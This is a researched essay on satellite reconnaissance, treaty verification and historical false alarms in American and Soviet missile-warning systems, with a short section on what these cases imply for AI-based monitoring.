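For decades very few states had reconnaissance satellites. The first five to operate their own were the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Israel and France, and all five already had nuclear weapons. Early and Gartzke, writing for the Lowy Institute, do not list nuclear weapons among their controls. Even a study that controlled for them would struggle to separate the effects of satellites from those of nuclear weapons, because the two nearly always occurred together.

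A few cases separate the effect of satellites from that of nuclear weapons, but they point in different directions. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, in 1982. Israel and Britain had nuclear weapons at the time but no reconnaissance satellites of their own. But the Soviet Union had both when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed river island in March 1969.

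Five satellite owners also make only ten pairs. Suppose one pair of states in 1,000 has a serious dispute each year. Even if satellites made no difference, ten such pairs would have an 82% chance of going 20 years without a serious dispute. Comparing each country before and after its first satellite would help to rule out lasting differences, such as geography, as explanations, but not other changes that happened at the same time.

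In research at the University of Georgia, Tilley found that states that spend more on civil space programmes tend to have stronger air and missile forces and to have taken part in recent conflicts. This suggests that space powers are not especially peaceful in general. It doesn't contradict Early and Gartzke, because Tilley used different measures. Civil space spending covers much more than reconnaissance, and taking part in a conflict includes starting one.

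States can also use satellites they do not own. Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, according to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*. France then stopped the sales, and the United States used its own satellites to help win the war that followed. Iraq would be counted in ownership data as having no satellites, even though it had images to help it plan an attack.

Satellite ownership has spread since the study's data end. Wilson (2021) cites a US Air Force report that counted 38 countries with reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites in 2018, and 666 such satellites in orbit. Thirty-eight owners make 703 pairs, so more wars between owners are likely even if satellites reduce the risk for each pair. India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, and the United States and Iran fought in 2026, although all four countries have satellites. These wars show that satellites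 on both sides do not guarantee peace, but only a new count of all the pairs could show whether the statistical pattern still holds.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

In January 2022, Early and Gartzke applied their theory in Good Authority to the Russian forces gathering around Ukraine. They argued that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine with a large invasion. It would need a bigger and riskier attack to make up for the loss of surprise, and they thought this could make President Putin hesitate. They did not predict that he would hold back, and they warned that satellites show what an army is doing but not why.

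Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. In an article for 360info that spring, Early and Gartzke treated the war as an exception, writing that "even a generally effective deterrent fails some of the time". Putin could not hide the military build-up, so he used it to make demands of NATO, and many observers suspected a bluff. The United States and Britain publicly predicted details of the attack, and Early and Gartzke say this forced Russian commanders to change their plans. Once the war began, satellite images helped Ukraine find Russian armoured columns and contradicted Russian denials of war crimes in Bucha.

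One war cannot disprove the claim that satellites make attacks less frequent. But the claim becomes untestable if we count every attack that doesn't happen as successful deterrence and every attack that does as an exception. A fairer test would be to list all the build-ups that satellites exposed and record how each one ended. Even then, some cases would be hard to classify. For example, Russia massed troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then withdrew many of them, and it may have been deterred, bluffing or rehearsing.

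Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, most of the doubt was about Russia's intentions. Several European governments did not expect a full-scale attack, and President Zelensky publicly urged calm. Nobody seriously disputed that the tanks were there, so sharper images would have changed few minds. AI that combined the images with other signs, such as the movement of medical supplies, might have made the warning more convincing, but it would still have had to estimate what one leader would decide.

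Satellites may also change how states attack. In 2014 Russia seized Crimea with soldiers in unmarked uniforms, which let it surprise Ukraine without massing a large army. If satellites lead aggressors to use such methods, a study of high-casualty disputes will find fewer of them even though states are still seizing territory. This shift could save lives, but it does not make aggressors easier to predict.

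### Counting missiles from orbit

The first American spy satellites provide more direct evidence of how surveillance can calm a rivalry. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) describes how poor intelligence in the 1950s led American officials to overestimate Soviet forces, and some of them argued for attacking before the Soviet Union grew stronger. In February 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 ICBMs by 1961. After the Corona satellites began to return film that August, the agency cut its estimate to between 10 and 25.

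Muszyński-Sulima argues that this evidence ended serious talk of a preventive war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, cloud had spoiled an attempt to photograph Cuba, but satellite images of Eastern Europe showed only limited military preparations there. President Kennedy could infer that the Soviet Union was not getting ready for a major war.

The same images could make an attack more tempting. A force of 10 to 25 missiles at known sites is much easier to destroy than a force of 200. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, White House staff studied a surprise strike on the Soviet force, but Kennedy did not order one. The American military remained interested in using satellites to find targets. In an article that the Space Policy Institute summarises, the historian Aaron Bateman (2024) examines how reconnaissance contributed to the US shift towards more flexible conventional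 and nuclear targeting late in the Cold War.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union gave this surveillance a legal basis in two agreements, one limiting missile defences and the other limiting offensive missiles. Each government used its own satellites, radars and listening posts to check that the other was complying. The agreements called these "national technical means" and did not mention spy satellites. Both sides promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring or deliberately hide weapons from it. They limited missile launchers partly because satellites could count silos and submarines under construction, but not missiles in storage.

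When one side suspected a violation, it could take the matter to a joint commission. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the missile-defence treaty prohibited one. The Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but it admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. The six-year dispute did little harm because the unfinished radar posed no immediate threat. Fear of nuclear retaliation also kept the peace, so satellites did more to make the treaty limits possible than to prevent a war.

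The promise of non-interference matters more now that more states can attack satellites. Gallagher and Sankaran write in *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities* that China and Russia have been developing ways to interfere with satellites in higher orbits, including those that warn of nuclear attack. *Space Sustainability* (2026) acknowledges that military satellites often reduce uncertainty, but warns that close approaches to other countries' spacecraft could lead to escalation.

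### Sensors in the Sinai passes

Under a September 1975 agreement with Egypt, reached after their 1973 war, Israel withdrew from the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes through the mountains of western Sinai. Up to 200 American civilians watched the passes from early 1976, using three small stations and fields of sensors that detected vibrations, sounds and heat from people and vehicles. Egypt and Israel each kept their own surveillance station in the area.

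When a sensor gave an alarm, the Americans checked what had caused it. If troops were entering a pass or preparing to, the Americans reported it to Egypt, Israel and the United Nations force stationed between the two armies. The Americans had only small arms for their own protection and no power to stop anyone, so any response was up to the two governments.

The sensors had an easier task than a missile-warning satellite. They covered a small area with little ordinary traffic, and someone could usually go and check an alarm. Both governments also received the same report from a country that neither wanted to offend. These conditions made false alarms easier to identify and less dangerous.

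The sensors were only part of the reason the peace held. United Nations troops separated the armies, both sides limited their forces near the line, and the United States gave aid to both. Egypt was also seeking a settlement, which led to a peace treaty in 1979. The sensors probably made it easier for Israel to give up the passes, since it would still be warned of an Egyptian advance.

### Listening for nuclear tests

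The network that monitors nuclear tests is the closest of these cases to autonomous surveillance. An international organisation in Vienna runs it for the members of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its stations record ground tremors and low-pitched sounds in the sea and air, and they sample the atmosphere for radioactive material. Computers match signals from different stations and draw up a first list of events. Analysts then remove false events and add ones the computers missed.

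Most seismic events that the monitoring network detects are earthquakes, and many of the rest are mining explosions. Tremors can show that an explosion took place, but usually only radioactive material can prove that it was nuclear. After North Korea's first test in October 2006, the tremors reached distant stations within minutes, and radioactive gas reached a station in northern Canada about two weeks later. Confirmation by a second type of sensor therefore took far longer than anyone would have during a missile attack. It can also fail, because an underground test may leak too little gas to detect. The network found none after North Korea's second test in 2009.

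The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization sends its monitoring data and analysis to member states, which decide for themselves whether a country has broken the ban. North Korea has not signed the treaty, but the UN Security Council imposed sanctions after its 2006 test. North Korea tested five more times, the last in 2017. The monitoring made secret tests harder but did not prevent testing, and North Korea announced its tests anyway.

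The treaty has still not taken effect. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists nine states that would have to ratify it first, including China, Russia and the United States. Until then, the organisation cannot send inspectors to the site of a suspected test. Even so, no state except North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. Much of this restraint comes from political pressure and from earlier test data, which left the established nuclear powers with less need to test than a new one had.

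### The warning centre that never opened

The cases above involved checking on forces or tests, with days or years to respond. In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to share warnings of missile launches within minutes. They had been discussing the idea since 1995, when Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in principle in 1998, but the talks stopped in spring 1999 because Russia objected to NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo, according to the Clinton Library's *Joint Data Exchange Center and Shared Early Warnings*.

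Fear of computer failures at the start of 2000 revived the plan. From 21 December 1999 to 16 January 2000, 18 Russian officers worked with Americans at a temporary centre at an air force base in Colorado. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Significance of Joint Missile Surveillance* explains that the Americans were fairly confident in their own warning system but less sure of Russia's. The computers caused no trouble, so the centre never faced a real scare, but the two sides showed that they could work together.

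The permanent joint warning centre was to be in Moscow, staffed around the clock by Americans and Russians. The White House's *Agreement on the Establishment of a Joint Warning Center* (2000) gives its purpose as reducing the danger of a launch on a false warning. The U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (2000) gives the centre's American and Russian heads equal rights. Each side would report, in close to real time if possible, the time, place and direction of a launch, the general type of missile and where it would probably land. The reports would not reveal which sensor supplied the data. They would cover the two sides' own missiles, some missiles from other countries, and space launches.

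The centre might have helped less than its supporters hoped, because an attacker would also deny attacking. Suppose Russian leaders think an alarm about American missiles has a 50% chance of being true. If the Americans would report "no launch" 99% of the time when they had not attacked and 95% of the time when they had, their report should lower the leaders' estimate only to 49%. But the Americans would have little reason to lie about another country's missile. If they would report "no launch" 99% of the time when there was no launch and 1% of the time when there was one, their report should lower the estimate from 50% to 1%.

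The centre would therefore have been most useful for launches by other countries and for explanations that Russia could check. If an American officer identified a research rocket and gave its planned route, Russian radar could confirm the route within minutes. Raw data from several satellites would also be harder to fake than a short report, but neither government wanted to reveal how well its sensors worked.

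The project failed over matters unrelated to missile warning, and the centre never opened. The ten-year agreement barred construction until the two sides had settled who would pay for any damage. Fox News reported in 2001 that Russia wanted the United States to accept liability and pay taxes on imported equipment. By 2007 the centre still did not exist, and Russian officials told Arms Control Today that its future depended on whether the United States put missile interceptors in Poland.

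Allies share warnings more easily than rivals do. Europe relies almost entirely on the United States for data on Russian missile launches, according to Euromaidan Press' *Europe abandoned at least three projects that could track Russia's Oreshnik* (2026). Rivals have had more success with announcing launches in advance, which requires no shared building and reveals nothing about anyone's sensors. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do so in 1988, and China and Russia signed a similar agreement in 2009. India and Pakistan give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests.

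### What nuclear experts expect from cooperation

Williams and colleagues, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters" (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) about the risk of nuclear war. The median expert estimated a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people in one or more incidents before 2045, while the median superforecaster estimated 1%. The participants then estimated how much various policies would reduce that risk.

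| Policy | Reduction in risk, experts | Reduction in risk, superforecasters | Chance of adoption, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| National reviews of how a nuclear weapon could be used by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Joint assessment of AI in nuclear command and control, and a halt to high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% |
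| Ratification of the test-ban treaty | 10% | 5% | 6.5% |

The survey's six general policies did not include a shared warning centre. The communications network comes closest, because a leader could use it to ask about an alarm. Sceptics pointed out that some states had failed to use existing hotlines and that a government could use the network to mislead others. Support for the reviews suggests that many experts take false alarms seriously, though some participants thought accidents contributed little to the total risk.

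The survey also provides weak evidence against the fear that better tracking will undermine deterrence. The median participant would not have changed their forecast on learning that missile submarines would become easier to detect by 2030, and those who did expect an effect disagreed about its direction. The evidence is weak because nobody has a record of forecasting nuclear wars and most participants lived in the United States or Western Europe. The survey does show that the argument has not persuaded most of the people who study the subject.

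### How much carries over to AI

Rivals accepted monitoring in these cases because they knew about it and had agreed on its purpose. AI makes that openness harder because other countries can track a satellite in orbit but cannot observe a program that searches its images for signs of an attack. A secret program may warn its owner, but it cannot deter an attacker who doesn't know it exists. If the owner reveals what the program looks for, the attacker can learn to avoid detection.

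The test-ban network partly avoids this problem by giving its members the data as well as the conclusions, so a government that distrusts the software in Vienna can analyze the data with its own. An AI system monitoring a ceasefire could likewise give both sides the images behind every alarm. Sharing missile-warning data would be much harder, because the data would reveal the strengths and weaknesses of sensors that each side needs in a war.

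The parties to the agreements also used the machines to answer narrow questions, such as whether a silo was new or a vehicle had entered a pass. AI could answer many more such questions at lower cost. A treaty could not easily define "preparing to attack", so an AI's judgement that a rival was doing so would carry much less authority than a photograph of a forbidden radar.

The sensors in Sinai and the test-ban network were not connected to weapons and were of little use for aiming them. Reconnaissance satellites have always been more dangerous in this respect. Software that can count mobile launchers for a treaty can also help to target them, and a promise not to use it that way would be hard to verify. Monitoring by a third party, as in Sinai, would reduce this danger if the third party kept the launchers' current locations secret and published only the totals.

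Cooperation may also stop when it is most needed. In 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Russia suspended data exchanges under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, though it said it would still respect the limits. The United States could still monitor Russia by satellite without its consent. A government that wants AI monitoring to continue through a crisis therefore needs its own sensors as well as an agreement, even though its rival may find those sensors more threatening than monitoring it has agreed to.

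## The record of false alarms in American missile warning

Enough records are now public to count the alarms in the American missile-warning system between January 1979 and June 1980. Screens repeatedly showed hundreds or thousands of Soviet missiles on their way, and bomber crews twice started their engines. The counts come from Senators Hart and Goldwater's October 1980 report for the Senate. White House and Pentagon memos released since then add details and sometimes contradict the report.

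### Three levels of conference

A missile display conference linked duty officers at NORAD in Colorado, the Pentagon, a reserve centre in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers. A threat assessment conference added senior officers and triggered early steps to protect forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president.

| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
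|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Routine conferences rose from about four a day to twelve, and the senators do not explain why. Officers held some of them because engineers had moved or adjusted a sensor, so the count partly reflects maintenance. Soviet missile tests also took up the duty officers' time. In *False Missile Alerts*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown (1980) told President Carter that there were 50 to 60 a year, and that officers quickly dismissed most of them because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless.

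The routine count leaves out errors that began in the computers or communications equipment. NORAD thought these happened two or three times a year, but nobody recorded them before June 1980. Two of the four threat assessment conferences resulted from errors in NORAD's computer system.

Earlier figures are hard to compare with these. In March 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, told President Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976 (Brzezinski, 1978, *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*). Three months later his military assistant, Colonel William Odom, reported a threat assessment conference prompted by a computer mistake at a radar, and called it the third such conference that year (Odom, 1978, *Daily Report Item*). Officials were probably using "false alarm" in a narrower sense, so these figures cannot show whether the system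 was getting worse.

### Real objects that looked like missiles

In October 1960, soon after the warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating, it picked up echoes from the rising moon and the system reported a missile attack. A radar pulse takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return. By then a radar has sent more pulses, so the late echo can look like a prompt one from a much closer object. Staff quickly realized the report was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

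At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon telephoned Odom after a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon reported a submarine-launched missile due to land about 280 km off the coast. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) called it "chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had high confidence in the system, and to wonder how to use the four or five minutes left. Under the rules, the Pentagon's duty officer should have called Brzezinski and Brown. The officer considered doing so, but no second radar confirmed the track, and the predicted time of impact was passing.

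A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with high confidence. Odom wrote that the track was accurate but that the object was falling out of orbit. High confidence meant that the radar had detected a real object, but not necessarily a missile. An AI that gave leaders a single confidence score could hide the same distinction.

Hart and Goldwater blamed the Mount Hebo alarm on a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) wrote in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that further investigation had made a falling object seem less likely. The software should have been able to tell such objects from missiles, and Odom thought the cause might never be known. The senators wrote a year later and may have known more, but they gave no evidence for their explanation.

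In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, during training. The sensors correctly detected the launches, and the only doubt was where one of the missiles was going. The computer calculated that it might land in an area that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. SAC changed its readiness, and the president's flying command post began to taxi. Five minutes after the threat assessment conference began, officers established that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, thought that the officers might have avoided the conference but that calling it was prudent.

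### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its new computer system with software that simulated a Soviet attack when, for reasons nobody could explain, the simulation passed into the live warning display. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Archive's account corrects the popular story that someone loaded the wrong training tape, which appears in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015), where a technician is blamed. The popular story also sets the alarm in the middle of the night, and UPI (2019) puts it at 3 a.m.

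The system automatically sent the false attack data to the other command posts. According to Brown, whose explanation Odom (1979) forwarded to the White House in *NORAD False Alarm*, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within 60 seconds because they also received data directly from the sensors. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had detected no launches. The Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, and its members judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

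Other records do not fit this account. In 2020 the National Security Archive reported that screens showed 1,400 missiles and that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". But NORAD officers told Senator Hart in December 1979 that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false.

Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's flying command post, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, while Wright says that bomber crews went to their aircraft and missile crews increased their readiness. Brown was writing within two weeks, but official accounts from that month contain errors. The State Department's *TNF* (1979), a telegram for briefing NATO allies, said the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. There had been no earlier alert, according to the National Security Archive,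 which cites Sagan.

The White House was not satisfied either. The Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* records Carter's note on Brown's memo that the alarm "should have been reported to me immediately". Brzezinski's deputy, David Aaron, called the explanation an "unbelievable fuzzy-ball" and said nobody could tell from it what had happened.

After the alarm, officials banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the live system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. In March 1980 test data entered the system as real twice more. On 5 March a radar's computer classified a simulated target as real, and the next day an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly. Staff recognised both errors quickly and no forces reacted, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980).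 The organisers of the 6 March test had told all participants about it 72 hours in advance and kept a voice line open. A separate test centre began work that September.

### Which night Brzezinski was telephoned

Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, told the most famous story about these alarms in his memoirs. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to say that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was about to telephone Carter when Odom called a third time and said other warning systems had detected no launches.

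The calls fit the night of 3 June 1980 better than either of the November 1979 dates given for them. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, connects the story with that night's alarm, which began at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington. The alarm lasted 33 minutes, long enough for three telephone calls, and the displays showed 200, 220 and 2,020 missiles, close to the numbers Gates remembered. Odom also listened to the Pentagon's conference that night and called it "eerie". In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November 1979. Brzezinski gave the date as 19 November in a 2013 interview, according to WTXL's *Nuclear false alarm in 1979 could have led to catastrophe*, but Hart and Goldwater list no threat assessment conference on that day.

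If the calls that woke Brzezinski came in June, newspapers may have been right that officials did not think the November alarm urgent enough to notify senior leaders. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) summarises one such report. The evidence for June is still indirect, and Brzezinski did not mention being woken when he wrote to Carter just after the June alarm in *Missile Warning Incident*.

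### The faulty chip of June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In late May 1980, a faulty chip in a communications computer apparently began replacing some zeros with 2s at random. On 28 May, the SAC display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and the display in Maryland briefly showed 9,000. No forces reacted, but NORAD began an investigation.

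The alarm on 3 June lasted much longer. Podvig pieced together this sequence from documents that disagree about some of the times.

| Minutes after first warning | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 after 18 seconds |
| 2 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to board and start their engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
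| 4 | SAC's display has cleared, and crews shut down their engines but stay on board |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon calls a missile display conference, and a display soon shows 220 ICBMs that have already landed |
| 24 | The Pentagon calls a threat assessment conference |
| 26 | Pacific Command's flying command post takes off |
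| 29 | NORAD formally reports no threat |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts recognised the error within minutes. No sensor had detected a launch, and the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack and differed between posts. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false missiles, so its officers had a correct picture but could not see what their system was sending to everyone else.

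Some forces continued to react after NORAD had rejected the warning. Pacific Command's aircraft took off because the threat assessment conference had triggered a standard procedure, and stayed in the air for several hours. The president's flying command post taxied into position, but an officer ordered it to stay on the ground.

NORAD then installed a program to catch the error and ran its computers in the same arrangement, hoping to reproduce the fault. The fault returned on 6 June, and the new program failed to stop it. SAC's display showed 2,000 ICBMs, the Pentagon's showed six missiles and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. SAC crews started their engines again. NORAD rejected the warning within four minutes, and the missile display conference ended soon afterwards, but SAC stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

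The 46-cent chip is the best explanation, but an incomplete one. Podvig notes that replacing zeros with 2s cannot produce 9,000 or 6. Brown wrote to Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again, and Carter marked the sentence with an exclamation mark.

### The repairs

Several changes made a repeat less likely. NORAD removed the missile count from its line-checking messages and added programs to check that outgoing messages matched the original data. It also gave its officers a display of what the other posts were receiving. SAC's duty officer had previously been required to alert the bomber crews at any sign of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to first compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors.

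These repairs applied the principle of two-sensor confirmation to people as well as equipment. The sensors already provided an independent check before June 1980, but SAC's procedure let crews start their engines before anyone used it. Hart and Goldwater also recommended that the commander who decides whether an attack is happening not be the one who responds to it. Everyone they questioned agreed, though hardly anyone had formally studied the matter.

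Some of the problems were foreseeable. GAO told Congress in 1981 that the Air Force had accepted NORAD's new computers in September 1979, two months before the simulated attack, despite GAO's warnings of serious problems with them. In 1985 GAO put the cost of repairing the chip and the testing arrangements at more than $16 million. It also found that year that false events "have not stopped", although Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures after 1980 had not triggered alerts.

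### How close the alarms came to war

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war in June 1980. The electronics had produced false information, but people had recognized it as false and nobody had done anything irrevocable. Hart and Goldwater thought SAC was right to start its bombers' engines, because bombers have only minutes to escape an attack and many more steps are needed before they fly a bombing mission. In a State Department memo, *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, Bartholomew (1980) compared the computer to a burglar alarm, with no direct part in decisions to retaliate.

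Brown was less calm in private than in public. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he told Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that the June incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He still believed that people would prevent an attack based on false information, but he worried that repeated false alarms could lead them to ignore a real one. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether officers who were good at dismissing stray data could recognise an attack that first appeared as stray data.

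Podvig doubts that the people performed as well as the senators thought. The officers had sensor data showing there was no attack, yet they gave weight to a display of random numbers. If everyone knew the warning was false, the Pentagon had no need to call a threat assessment conference ten minutes later. The senators said the officer who called it wanted to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, which Podvig finds "way too generous". He also does not see why SAC sounded another alert on 6 June, when everyone already knew the system was producing errors. He thinks people followed checklists built on the assumption that the Soviet Union could attack at any moment.

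This criticism is convincing, but it does not show that a launch was near. On 3 June the checklists led to running engines and one unnecessary flight, and the conference never grew to include the president. The officers could also ask NORAD, whose staff knew what the sensors had detected. Podvig asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an AI's assessment instead of a number. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because its staff might not have known how the AI reached its conclusion.

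Critics also say that the United States was lucky with timing. Wright argues that officers doubted the November warning partly because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and that an unrelated missile launch at the same time would have made it more convincing. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* makes the same point about Soviet test launches. With 55 tests a year at random times, the chance of one in any given hour is about 0.6%, so a test was unlikely to coincide with any single alarm. Most tests would also have looked harmless, but during a crisis launches and alerts would not come at random.

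Calm politics is a weaker explanation for why American officers rejected the warnings of June 1980. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan six months earlier, and relations were bad. But the two countries were not in a military confrontation, and none of these alarms shows what officers would have done if they had already expected an attack.

The precautions could also have alarmed Moscow. Within a week of the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Odom, in *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, dismissed the complaint as propaganda to influence NATO's coming decision on new missiles in Europe. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the concern was reasonable and worried about American complacency. Brezhnev cited reports of the incident, and it is unclear whether Soviet sensors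 had detected the American alert at the time. After the June alarms, journalists asked an American defence official whether such an alert could set off a chain reaction. The official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do".

### What the counts can show

People stopped almost all doubtful warnings at the lowest level. In 18 months, officers evaluated 147 possible threats and held only four threat assessment conferences. They dealt with alarms from many causes, including some nobody had foreseen.

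The counts are much weaker evidence about the chance of war. Even if each of the 147 evaluations had had a 2% chance of leading to a missile attack conference, there would have been about a 5% chance that none did. A 2% rate would have meant waking the president about twice a year on average. The senators state that no such conference had ever taken place, which makes a rate that high unlikely, but they give no count of possible threats before 1979. The counts also don't show how often a president at such a conference would have ordered a launch.

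The evaluations were also not independent tests of the system, because one chip apparently caused all three incidents in May and June 1980. A cross-check that works against one fault may also fail against another. In November 1979 and June 1980, working sensors contradicted the computers. On 3 October 1979, however, a sensor reported a missile, and officers had to rely on the absence of a report from another radar, with only minutes to spare.

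Peacetime records provide some evidence about missed launches. According to a White House memo from early 1978, published by the Office of the Historian, the sensors recorded launches somewhere in the world almost every day, so their operators had long experience of how reliable they were. Those launches were mostly tests and space flights, recorded while the sensors were not under attack. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts soon after an attack began, leaving the United States dependent on whatever survived.

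## Soviet and Russian warning systems in crises

American officers rejected most false warnings by checking other sensors that were working normally. Soviet officers had fewer sensors to check, and in 1983 they had more reason to expect an attack. The United States was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

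### The sunlight alarm of September 1983

The first Soviet warning satellites, called Oko ("eye"), could not pick out a missile against the Earth's surface. According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, the designers therefore chose orbits from which a rising missile would appear against black space. Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit that took it almost 40,000 km from the Earth, where it viewed the American missile fields past the edge of the planet. It had this view for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites.

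Direct sunlight, or sunlight reflected from clouds, could blind a satellite, so the designers planned for up to nine satellites, with several watching the same area at once. Podvig's estimates of the satellites' working lives imply that seven were operating on 26 September 1983. The system had gone on combat duty only the year before, after a long series of breakdowns. Only seven of the first 13 satellites had worked for more than 100 days.

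Shortly after midnight Moscow time, the computers falsely reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. It was afternoon over the American missile fields, and the software had mishandled reflected sunlight.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer who doubted the warning. In a 2013 BBC interview, quoted in WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77* (2017), he recalled sitting for a few seconds and staring at a red screen with the word "launch" on it. His orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Instead he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* gives two reasons for his judgement besides the small number of missiles: he distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing.

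Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of an American ICBM, compared with about 30 from the satellites, according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that became public in 2015. Even in a real attack, the radar screens would have been empty for about the first 17 minutes. If Petrov reported a false alarm before then, he had no useful evidence from radar.

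Petrov could not have launched anything himself. The board believed that at most three political leaders could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and it found no evidence that generals could do so alone. If Petrov had reported an attack, his commanders, the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, whose kidneys failed at about that time, would still have had to believe the report. The leaders would probably have had no more than ten minutes to decide. But Soviet planners had built the system to detect a massive attack and did not require it to catch isolated launches, so a report of five missiles would have been a weak reason to retaliate.

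The false alarm is well established, but there is little evidence of what happened in the bunker. Podvig covers the incident in one sentence and refers readers to another researcher's analysis of the cause. Almost everything known about Petrov's reasoning comes from interviews he gave years later, and little is publicly known about how his superiors reacted or how far up the chain of command the warning went.

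### RYAN and the officers who did not believe it

Petrov was able to tell his superiors that he thought the warning was wrong. Meanwhile, officers of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, were sending Moscow alarming reports that they themselves did not believe.

In May 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for war and might strike first with nuclear weapons. He ordered them to look for signs of an attack. The operation became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

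The KGB also used a computer model it had developed in the 1970s. The model processed about 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, and some 200 employees kept it up to date. It set American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. The KGB's experts considered a score of 60 safe and 70 more comfortable. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB would tell the political leaders that it could not guarantee the country's security.

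The KGB model's score measured relative strength, so a weak Soviet economy could lower it even if Washington was not considering an attack. With no nuclear war to learn from, the KGB had chosen its data based on what it believed had decided the Second World War. The board suspected that a numerical score appealed to Soviet leaders because most of them had trained as engineers. But it could not tell how much the model influenced them, and it found no sign that military plans were tied to the score.

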